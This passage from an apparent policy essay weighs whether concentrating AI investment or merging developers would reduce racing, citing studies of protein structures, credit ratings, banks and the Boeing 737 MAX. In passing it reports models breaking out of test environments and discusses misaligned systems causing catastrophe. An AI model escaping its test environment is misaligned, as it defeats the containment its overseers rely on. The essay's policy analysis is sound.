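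American investors cannot remove competition from downloadable Chinese models by concentrating their money at home. A customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its developer runs out of funds. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the American ones. A leading company can therefore charge a high price for a given level of ability only until a free model matches it, so it has to keep producing better models to keep its customers. The race with China also gives politicians a reason to oppose restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

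### Why two years cannot settle the question

The events of 2025 and 2026 count against the simplest version of the idea, that competitive pressure will ease if investors put most of their money into a few developers. Investors did this on an unprecedented scale, but the developers' own staff still described a race they could not leave, and new labs still raised billions.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much weaker on whether one developer with a long lead would slow down, because no developer had such a lead. Capital went to several close rivals, and none of the three kinds of concentration occurred on its own. The largest developers did not merge, the gaps between them stayed at a few months, and the cross-holdings grew mainly through deals that also paid for more chips.

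Other changes could explain both the restraint and the haste. Models became able to prove famous theorems and to break out of test environments. OpenAI acted after one of these escapes and after a model failed its tests, which suggests it was responding to danger rather than to a change in its market position. In the two-developer example at the start, raising the risk made mutual care an equilibrium even though the competition did not change. Political conditions were changing too. The developers signed the White House accord in September, and by November calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. A company that expects regulation may slow down early to influence the rules or to look responsible when they arrive.

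Anthropic's funding was also partly a result of its success in the race, since investors gave it more money because its models were selling well. Even if Anthropic had become more careful as it grew richer, we could not tell whether the money, the lead or its more capable models was the cause.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a lead allows caution. Anthropic had the highest valuation and the most revenue of any specialised AI developer, and it chose to wait although no accident had forced it to. RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, suggests that a pause had become less risky because American companies had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American models, and the Chinese companies had begun to fall behind. But this is a guess about motives, and OpenAI held back a model two months earlier even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue and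 valuation.

Nobody can observe how the same developers would have behaved if investors had divided the money among ten of them, and the pressure might have been worse. Researchers could learn more by following each developer over time and checking whether it tests for longer, or delays more training runs, when its nearest rival falls further behind. They would need the dates on which companies finish training, begin testing and start using each model internally, including the models they never release. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these dates, and a few years of them would be better evidence of competitive pressure than funding totals.

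## Does less competition make organisations more careful in other fields?

Until someone collects those dates, the best measurements of how competition affects care come from outside AI. The studies of airlines with shared owners tracked fares, which are a poor guide to safety. In a few other fields, researchers have compared the quality of the work, or the risks organisations took, under stronger and weaker competition.

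### Protein structures and the fear of coming second

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the experiment resolved and how well the model fits data the team had set aside. The first team to publish a structure gets more of the credit, and teams usually don't know how far their rivals have got.

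In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures to study whether competition lowers quality. To estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved it, they predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure, using details such as the protein's species, its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

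Among the 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, the promising ones were over 60% more likely to involve two teams in a late-stage race. Teams finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Losses of this size matter in practice, because about 35% of these laboratories' structures were already too coarse for designing drugs, by one published threshold.

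The gap in quality changed little when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, which they did to check whether important proteins are harder to work on and so would have lower-quality structures even without racing. The gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations between projects led by the same scientist. Hill and Stein also compared other laboratories with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve a wide variety of proteins and which have less interest in being first. These groups publish papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

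If promising proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for structural genomics groups too. The quality of their work did fall as proteins became more promising, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the additional fall in ordinary laboratories, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. Structural genomics groups also spent almost two months longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while ordinary laboratories spent about two and a half months less.

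The comparison is good but imperfect. Structural genomics groups tend to work on smaller and simpler proteins, and they finish more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom write a paper. They had rivals but cared less about beating them, so the result is better evidence for making winning less important, for example by sharing the rewards, than for reducing the number of competitors.

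A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost identical. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of pressure. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the extra competition corresponded to a fall in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. That is a large fall for such a small change in probability, so something else about human proteins may have contributed.

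Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked each one to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10% or above 90%. Those who expected to be alone said they would take 17 months to finish, and those who expected a rival said 11. Those expecting a rival also scored 3.4% lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. Researchers in other sciences mostly answered the same way. These are stated intentions, and only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it, but because the level of competition was assigned at random, differences in protein difficulty can't explain the results.

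Of this evidence, the survey comes closest to measuring what happens when a rival disappears. Its two groups differ roughly as a sole developer differs from a developer with one rival, and the answers suggest that removing the last rival would gain a good deal of time. They do not show how much slower a team with three rivals would be than a team with four.

### A third credit rating agency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors want accurate ratings, but the companies being rated pay for them and want high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

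Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to examine how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies rated about one company in five one step better. The ratings also became less informative. Companies with a speculative or "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer, investment-grade rating when Fitch issued 13% of the ratings in an industry, but only 2.2 times as likely when it issued 31%.

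Those two multiples come from a comparison with fewer than 200 defaults that does not control for differences between industries or years. With controls for both, the power of ratings to predict default still fell by almost two thirds. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that a reputation for accuracy is worth less when competition reduces an agency's future profits. An agency then has less reason to disappoint a paying customer to protect its future business.

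In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this. They also used Fitch's market share, but found that it was unrelated to ratings after they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries whose ratings would have been higher anyway. Becker and Milbourn had checked for this and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, but industries can differ in other ways.

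The effect of competition may depend as much on who the new competitor is as on how many competitors there are. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P's and Moody's ratings of government debt were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. Its evidence also suggests that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. In insurance, ratings became more informative when a second agency challenged a monopoly, according to a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips that Becker and Milbourn cite. A third competitor may therefore reduce the quality of ratings even if a second improved it.

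These results may be more relevant to AI auditors than to AI developers. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own outside auditor. If many auditors compete for a few wealthy customers, each has a reason to be lenient, like a rating agency that could lose a client to Fitch.

### Banks with more to lose

The reputation argument has an older version in banking. A bank's charter value is the value of the profits it can expect if it stays in business, which it loses if it fails. Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn 5, or risky loans that earn 20 half the time and ruin it the other half. Deposit insurance repays its customers if it fails, so its owners lose only their future profits. If those profits are worth 20, the owners expect 25 from the safe loans and 20 from the risky ones. If competition reduces the future profits to 5, they expect 10 from the safe loans and 12.5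 from the risky ones, so they have a reason to choose the risky loans.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed this as the reason American deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for decades. In his account, more competition had lowered charter values, and banks had responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. He tested the idea on data from 85 large bank holding companies, covering 1970 to 1986, and found that those with more market power took less risk. The more recent *Bank Risk Taking* also finds that American banks with more power over their depositors take significantly less credit risk.

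*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) points out that borrowers' own choices can reverse the result. A bank with little competition can charge higher interest on its loans. A borrower who pays high interest keeps little of the profit from a safe project, so a riskier project with a bigger possible payoff becomes more tempting, and if it fails the bank bears much of the loss. Banks in a concentrated market can therefore end up with riskier loans even if they are cautious themselves. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) presents a later model in which banks can also hold a riskless asset, and more competition still lowers their risk of failure.

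Boyd and de Nicoló reviewed the existing studies and called the evidence "mixed". One difficulty is that competition often increases alongside other changes that could affect risk-taking. *Financial liberalization and bank risk taking* notes that when governments loosen the rules, banks can also enter foreign markets and unfamiliar businesses. These opportunities may lead them to take more risks even if competition has not changed. The same difficulty complicates the record of AI developers in 2025 and 2026.

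Keeley's argument is the most encouraging of these for concentrating investment, because it suggests that a developer with a large and secure future income would be careful in order to protect it. But a bank's charter is valuable even if the bank grows slowly, whereas much of a leading AI developer's value depends on investors expecting it to keep growing. If caution slowed that growth, the developer could lose some of the value that was supposed to make it careful.

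### Boeing's only large rival

The number of large passenger-jet manufacturers had already fallen to two when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (figures from JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)).

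Production pressure is the first theme of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report (2020) on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with its rival Airbus's new A320neo. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), this led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule. Boeing was responding to an aircraft that Airbus had already announced, which fits the prediction that a developer that is behind but still in contention will take the most risks.

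The other four themes concern faulty assumptions in the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf and sometimes did not alert the agency to possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A company without rivals could have had all of these problems, and might have had even more influence over its regulator.

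The case shows that two competitors can race. It does not show whether one manufacturer or three would have been more careful. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report to explain two crashes, not to compare industries. Many aircraft that Boeing and Airbus developed in competition have had good safety records, so rivalry was at most part of the cause of the crashes.

### Which field is most like AI development?

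These fields differ in what an organisation gains by finishing first, how soon anyone can detect poor work, and who suffers from it.

| Field | When outsiders can detect poor work | What the first to finish gains | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Once the structure is public | More attention | Later scientists |
| Credit ratings | Often years later, when a company defaults | Little, since agencies do not race to finish | Investors |
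| Banking | When loans go bad | Little | The deposit insurer and the bank's owners |
| Passenger jets | Partly during certification, and sometimes only after a crash | Orders that would otherwise go to the rival | Passengers and crew |
| Frontier AI | Partly in tests, and perhaps only after use begins | Unknown, but possibly very large | Potentially everyone, including the developer |

The passenger jet industry is the closest overall match to AI development. A few large companies sell successive versions of a complex product, and safety work delays each version. Customers cannot inspect the product for hidden faults, and a failure can kill people who had no part in the decisions behind it. The regulator also relied partly on Boeing employees, much as outside assessors of AI models rely on developers for access. But a single case is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

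The strongest evidence comes from structural biology, which resembles AI in a narrower way. A developer with a nearly finished model, like a biologist with a nearly finished structure, has to decide how much longer to work on it without knowing how close a rival is. Valuable projects also attract more competitors in both fields. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern wherever people agree on which projects are valuable, losing leaves a competitor significantly worse off, and quality comes from steady work. AI clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only if more months of testing and safety research reliably make a model safer, and a sudden insight might matter more.

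The reward for winning a race is modest in structural biology. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If such a small reward makes scientists hurry, a much larger one could have a stronger effect on AI companies. But a biologist loses little if a structure is poor, so these scientists, like the volunteers in the race experiment, may be more careless than a developer that feared a catastrophe would be.

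Mistakes are also much easier to correct in biology. Later teams solved many of the rushed proteins again, which made up about 75% of the loss of quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. They estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Boeing's mistakes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. A developer whose AI system caused a global catastrophe might be unable to correct the mistake at all.

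## Could governments concentrate AI development instead?

Some people want governments to concentrate AI development, because leaving the industry's structure to investors may seem reckless if a catastrophe could cause irreversible harm. A government can spend heavily without expecting a profit, and it can make companies pool work that they now duplicate. Unlike an investor, it can also forbid the companies it doesn't select from continuing to develop AI.

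If three developers each spend $10 billion training similar models, a single project with the same total budget could train one such model and have $20 billion left for safety research. It could also spend all $30 billion on a much larger model. Pooling makes both safety research and faster development more affordable, and whoever runs the project chooses between them.

One weakness of market mergers is that researchers can leave and found another lab. A government with the power to stop the losing developers could also deny chips or permission to train large models to the new lab. A milder option, suggested by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is to run a cautious public project alongside the private ones.

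### National champions

Governments already favour particular AI companies, but usually to win the race. A national champion is a company that a government helps grow so that it can compete with foreign rivals.

Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) reports that state-backed investment is changing how Chinese technology companies raise money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in DeepSeek's latest round. But China does not seem to be putting all its public money into one developer. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) compares three national-level funds that invest in AI and have very different portfolios. In October, an official said that the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had backed a number of good projects, but did not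 name them. Funds investing in parallel can easily end up supporting competitors.

The American government has considered taking stakes in several competing AI developers at once. In June 2026, President Trump said it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Sam Altman then reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House.

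Equal stakes in every leading American company would make the government a common owner, with the same share of the profits whichever company won, rather than create a champion. The government already has a similar interest through corporation tax, which takes 21% of taxable profits, so a 5% stake would not change its position much. The companies would have as much reason to race as before, unless the government used its shares to slow them down.

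Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. This argument is about who should own the labs, but a government that owned all of them could still let them compete, much as branches of the armed forces compete for funding.

### Would one Western project end the race?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is the most thorough analysis of a state-led merger. It considers what would happen if the United States merged all Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Forethought (2024), a research group, published it as a rough note and invited criticism.

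A single project would have no Western competitor to beat. Forethought expects this to reduce racing at home, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another. The project should also be compared with several well-regulated projects, where regulation might already have removed much of the pressure. Competition can also sometimes improve safety, and a merger would remove the incentives behind this. Competing companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

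Concentrating AI development could widen or narrow the United States' lead over China. Pooling Western computing power might speed up American development, and the United States could use the extra lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it might do so more efficiently. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, or the project could lose the new ideas that competing labs would have produced.

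Suppose, for illustration, that American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 33. Suppose also that merging the American projects would save the Americans six months.

| | United States arrives | China arrives | Longest pause before China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| One American project, no Chinese response | Month 18 | Month 33 | 15 months |
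| One American project, China saves 4 months | Month 18 | Month 29 | 11 months |
| One American project, China saves 8 months | Month 18 | Month 25 | 7 months |

The merger lengthens the possible pause only if it saves the United States more time than it saves China. Even in the second row, the pause ends in month 33, exactly when it would have ended without a merger. The merger adds no time overall, but it moves six months from before the dangerous stage to after its start. Forethought thinks that time is especially valuable, because safety work can do the most good between human-level AI and superintelligence. If China speeds up, however, everyone has less time in total. (With several American projects, the nine-month pause would also need a common rule, since no developer would want to stop alone.)

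Being able to pause for longer helps only if the project actually pauses. Forethought points out that a government that merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to stop, even with a larger lead. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Goldstein and Salib describe a more frightening risk. In a race for decisive military technology, the country that is behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, so a lead large enough to let the leader slow down may also make an attack more likely.

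### Protecting the lead from theft

China could also shorten the lead by stealing the leading model's weights. Forethought expects one project to be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might start earlier and try harder. A large enough project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate companies combined.

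Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which can mount serious attacks and would have even more reason to attack a merged project. It also thinks the government could secure several projects by protecting them or setting strict standards. Some critics doubt this, because a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. An objection to merging is that the project may reach a given level of capability sooner, and so have less time to prepare its defences before it needs them.

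### A tentative verdict against merging

Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good or bad. Its best guess is that a merger would be bad overall, because the benefits would not make up for concentrating so much power. It thinks China would probably race harder, while regulation could control the worst of the racing between Western companies.

This verdict depends on several assumptions that Forethought itself questions. China may have too few chips to speed up much, in which case a merger would increase the American lead. Regulation may also fail, which looks more likely than it did in 2024 because the White House accord leaves every developer free to choose its own speed. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought this risk was much higher would worry less about which people controlled the AI,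 since people might not control it at all.

Forethought disagrees with some supporters of a merger, who argue that it is inevitable and that governments should therefore start designing a good one. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs each project 100 and the market is worth 250, two projects can split the market and each make a profit of 25. A government can also control companies through contracts and partnerships without merging them.

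The leader might still pull so far ahead that it had no close competitors. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that the government could require the leader to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips.) This would protect competition, but keeping rivals close behind would also give the leader less time to pause for safety.

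### When each project is another chance of disaster

The strongest reply to Forethought is that each independent project is like a draw from a pool of possible AIs, some aligned with human aims and some not. If one misaligned system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, more projects mean more chances of producing such a system. On this argument, extra projects would be dangerous even without the racing that Forethought counts as a harm.

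If each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 10% with one project, 27% with three and 41% with five. For three projects together to be as safe as one, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 3.5%, so regulation that made them only somewhat more careful would not be enough.

This argument is weaker if the projects' risks are linked. Developers use similar methods, so their systems may share the same faults. If all five projects would fail for one common reason, the total risk is still 10%, and the fifth project adds none. Polborn's model differs on this same point from the version of Gan's in which every developer adds its own hazard.

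The number of new models also matters more than the number of organisations. A merged project that trained as many models as the separate companies had would have just as many chances of producing a bad one. Merging would help only if the project trained fewer models or examined each one more carefully. And the argument assumes that attack is much easier than defence, so that good systems could not contain a bad one. If they could, having several independent developers might offer protection.

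### Four ways to bring development together

Proposals for state-led concentration target different kinds of competition. A single national project would mainly reduce competition between American companies. Other proposals also try to reduce competition with other countries, or to put the United States in a position where it could safely ignore them.

| Design | Who takes part | What happens to private developers | Race it mainly addresses |
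|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | The American government and leading American labs | They merge or close, or in a milder version do only their riskiest work under government control | Between American companies |
| "CERN for AI" | A growing group of countries and companies | Members gradually pool their work, while outsiders fall behind | Between members, whatever their country |
| Joint US-China laboratory | Both governments and a leading lab from each country | Two labs merge, and the rest continue without comparable state support | Between the two countries |
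| Consolidation inside the United States | The American government, existing labs and foreign researchers | They stay separate but accept tighter security | Between the United States and its rivals |

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes the milder kind of national project. The government would make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cooperate and sort their work by risk. The companies could continue low-risk work, including almost all their commercial products. For models somewhat more powerful than existing ones, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks.

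FAI hoped to end the arms race between the companies without slowing AI down. It wanted the government to train models that were too expensive for any company, so that researchers could study their dangers years before such models reached the market. In 2023 this seemed affordable. Training GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million, while the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $24 billion in today's money. By November 2026, Anthropic's listing alone had raised more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A government would now find it hard to get years ahead of the companies through spending alone, and would probably have to restrict their training or take over some of their chips.

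The "CERN for AI" is named after the European physics laboratory that many countries jointly fund and run. In Miles Brundage's version, described in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a small coalition of companies and countries would grow over time and work for civilian purposes. It would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then develop AI well beyond human ability and share the benefits. Brundage puts security first because reckless outsiders could otherwise steal what the project achieved.

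This order is an advantage over merging the labs, because members could start by sharing a site and its guards while keeping their own chips. Brundage argues that once the project was far ahead, it could take as long as it needed over safety, and a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely. But a coalition that starts small has to pass through a period when its lead is only moderate, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, this is when those left behind take the most risks. Brundage is not certain the plan is right and thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed proposal.

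A joint US-China laboratory would include the rival most likely to be left out of the other designs. Goldstein and Salib imagine OpenAI merging with DeepSeek. The new lab would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since the best model is of little use without the chips to run it.

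Sharing a model costs its owner almost nothing, so the two countries could in principle just promise to exchange their best ones, but either could keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint lab the best in the world, so that both countries know they are using the most advanced AI available. This design could end the race between the two countries, but the lab would still have to stay ahead of every other developer. If it paused for a year, a private company might overtake it, and each government would again have a reason to support its own champion.

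The United States could concentrate AI development within its borders without merging any companies. The aim would be to attract so much of the world's talent, and guard the results so closely, that no other country could overtake it if the American government later ordered a slowdown. The government could let more foreign graduates stay, especially those from China, who face long waits for employment-based green cards because American law limits each country's share. It could also treat frontier models as controlled technology and require background checks on foreign staff who work on them.

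Each researcher who moved would strengthen one side and weaken the other, which a subsidy cannot do. But some of them would also speed up American AI progress, and the companies would keep racing each other until the government gave the order. The plan has also become harder to carry out because China's share of the top AI researchers has risen to about two fifths.

### A project with no rival can still hurry

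All these designs assume that people who no longer have to beat a rival will slow down. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample. The United States and Britain feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but in November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested a bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan that August.

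The project had acquired other purposes by then. The war with Japan continued, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The project had also cost a great deal, and its scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. A national AI project would probably have similar reasons to continue if China fell behind, such as military uses, promised medical advances and the need to justify its budget.

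The Manhattan Project's secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long, either. Soviet spies inside the project passed on its designs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because the Manhattan Project turned a small research effort into a huge one, whereas an AI project would merge companies that are already working at full speed. The example shows that a government project can keep hurrying after its rival drops out, but it doesn't show that merging rivals would make them faster.

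People also use the name "Manhattan Project" to mean different things. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission called for a similar programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". A government that set up a single project for these reasons would design it to race.

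*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an international project would probably go too far. Its managers would face thousands of research proposals from optimistic scientists, many of them promising cures or great wealth, and might have to refuse them for decades. Officials who thought their job was to approve research would eventually say yes.

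Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two disasters in 1986. The operators at Chernobyl had already attempted their safety test in three earlier years, and NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* three times in the days before it exploded. They argue that another delay would have been embarrassing in both cases. State bodies made both decisions without trying to finish before a competitor, so removing competitors would not have relieved the pressure. Two disasters are too few to establish how often managers give in to it, and many organisations do cancel tests and launches.

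*If Anyone Builds It* also points out that a joint project would have time to be careful only if governments banned similar work everywhere else. Its deeper objection is that nobody knows how to build such AI safely, so bringing the world's experts together would be like bringing its alchemists together. This objection favors a ban without the project. People who are more hopeful about safety research might still support the project because it could make a ban easier to accept, since countries that gave up their own work would share in the results.

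### American and Chinese policy in late 2026

Neither government has adopted any of these designs, but the two have begun to talk about the risks. When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical descriptions from the two governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

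Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to keep competing. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

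At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

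These agreements could prevent some accidents from turning into conflicts. A government that learned quickly about a rival's runaway system would be less likely to mistake it for an attack. Shared testing methods might also help each side judge how careful the other was. But neither measure reduces what a country gains by developing advanced AI first, so the incentive to race remains.

The United States is meanwhile trying to keep its lead by restricting China's access to chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations just after the summit. These curbs could make a later American pause safer by slowing China down. They are compatible with a national project or with consolidation inside the United States, but hard to reconcile with a joint laboratory, which would require the United States to share computing power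 almost equally with China.

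## What are the economic, political and legal objections?

A government that wanted to merge its AI labs could change the law to allow it, but investors and companies have to work within existing competition law, which is based on the idea that rivalry benefits customers. Economists and political critics also have objections that would remain even if every merger were legal.

### Higher prices and a single point of failure

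Companies with fewer rivals can usually charge more and offer less variety. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that competition would also keep the American AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture". If most hospitals, banks and power companies used one developer's model, a fault in it could disrupt them all at once, and they would have no other supplier to turn to.

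The higher prices would be worth paying if the merger slightly reduced the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it costs customers an extra $200 billion a year for two years. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if a catastrophe would destroy just one year's output, lowering the risk by 0.4 percentage points would justify the cost. In Gan's main scenario, going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. In Polborn's model, the same merger raises the risk, so customers would pay more and be less safe. Whether the higher prices are justified therefore depends on whether the merger makes developers more careful, which cannot be determined from price data.

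The risk of a monoculture is harder to dismiss because it is itself a safety problem. How much a merger would worsen it depends on whether competing models have different faults. Researchers could measure this by checking how often an attack that defeats one company's model also defeats the others. If it nearly always does, customers already have something close to a monoculture, and a merger would remove little protection.

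### Competition and innovation

Concentration could also weaken innovation. The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 study of British companies between 1973 and 1994 by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation was highest at a middling level of competition and lower at both extremes, so a graph of the results looks like an upside-down U.

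Aghion and colleagues explain the shape with two opposing effects. Suppose that a company ahead of its only rival earns 50 and the rival earns nothing. If the two are level, each earns 20 when competition is mild and 5 when it is fierce. A level company gains 30 by pulling ahead under mild competition and 45 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it innovate more. But a company that is behind gains 20 by catching up under mild competition and 5 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it innovate less. When competition is weak, most industries contain level companies, and stronger competition makes them innovate faster. When competition is very strong, one of two level companies pulls ahead so quickly that most industries consist of a leader and a laggard with little to gain from catching up.

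People usually cite this finding in favour of moderate competition because they want more innovation. Someone who wants AI to slow down would prefer very weak or very strong competition. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so they resemble the closely matched companies in the study, and softer competition should slow them down. But if competition is already past the point where innovation peaks, reducing it modestly could encourage the laggards and speed up the whole field. The evidence for the curve is also uncertain. Aamir Hashmi later found no such peak in American data, only slightly less innovation where competition was stronger. The curve also relies on profit margins to measure competition, and these don't show how many competitors there are.

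Slower progress would also delay things that people want, such as new medicines. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and concentration delays it by a year. For someone who counts only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about one eightieth of a percentage point, which is a million divided by eight billion. That is a small reduction, but a slowdown might not achieve it if having fewer labs also meant fewer independent ideas about safety. One useful check would be how often safety methods invented at one lab have worked at another.

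### The cost of backing the wrong developer

When several developers compete, customers and investors can abandon one that proves careless. Concentrating investment removes some of that choice. An investor who backed only the front-runner in early 2023 would have chosen OpenAI, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue three years later. Misjudging a developer's safety could be much harder to reverse than misjudging its revenue.

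How reliably a funder must identify the careful developer depends on how risky a race would be. Suppose a careful sole developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 40%, while a race between the two would run a 35% risk. Backing one of them is worthwhile if the funder has more than a one-in-six chance of choosing the careful one. If regulation had already lowered the risk of the race to 20%, that chance would have to exceed two in three. In the earlier example, a funder who chose a developer that passed the safety assessment had a 69% chance of being right, which is just enough, but the chance fell to 53% once careless developers learned to pass.

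The objection also applies more to some of the three kinds of concentration than to others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, all developers have the same motives and a merger helps by reducing the number racing, so it hardly matters which ones remain. Giving one developer a large lead depends heavily on choosing the right one. Shared stakes don't require the funder to choose. If developers differ in how careful they are by more than competition changes their behaviour, then which developers remain matters more than how many, and a funder who cannot tell which are more careful should prefer shared stakes.

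### A bust could choose the survivors

Concentration could also happen without anyone planning it. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a collapse like those of the railroad era could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

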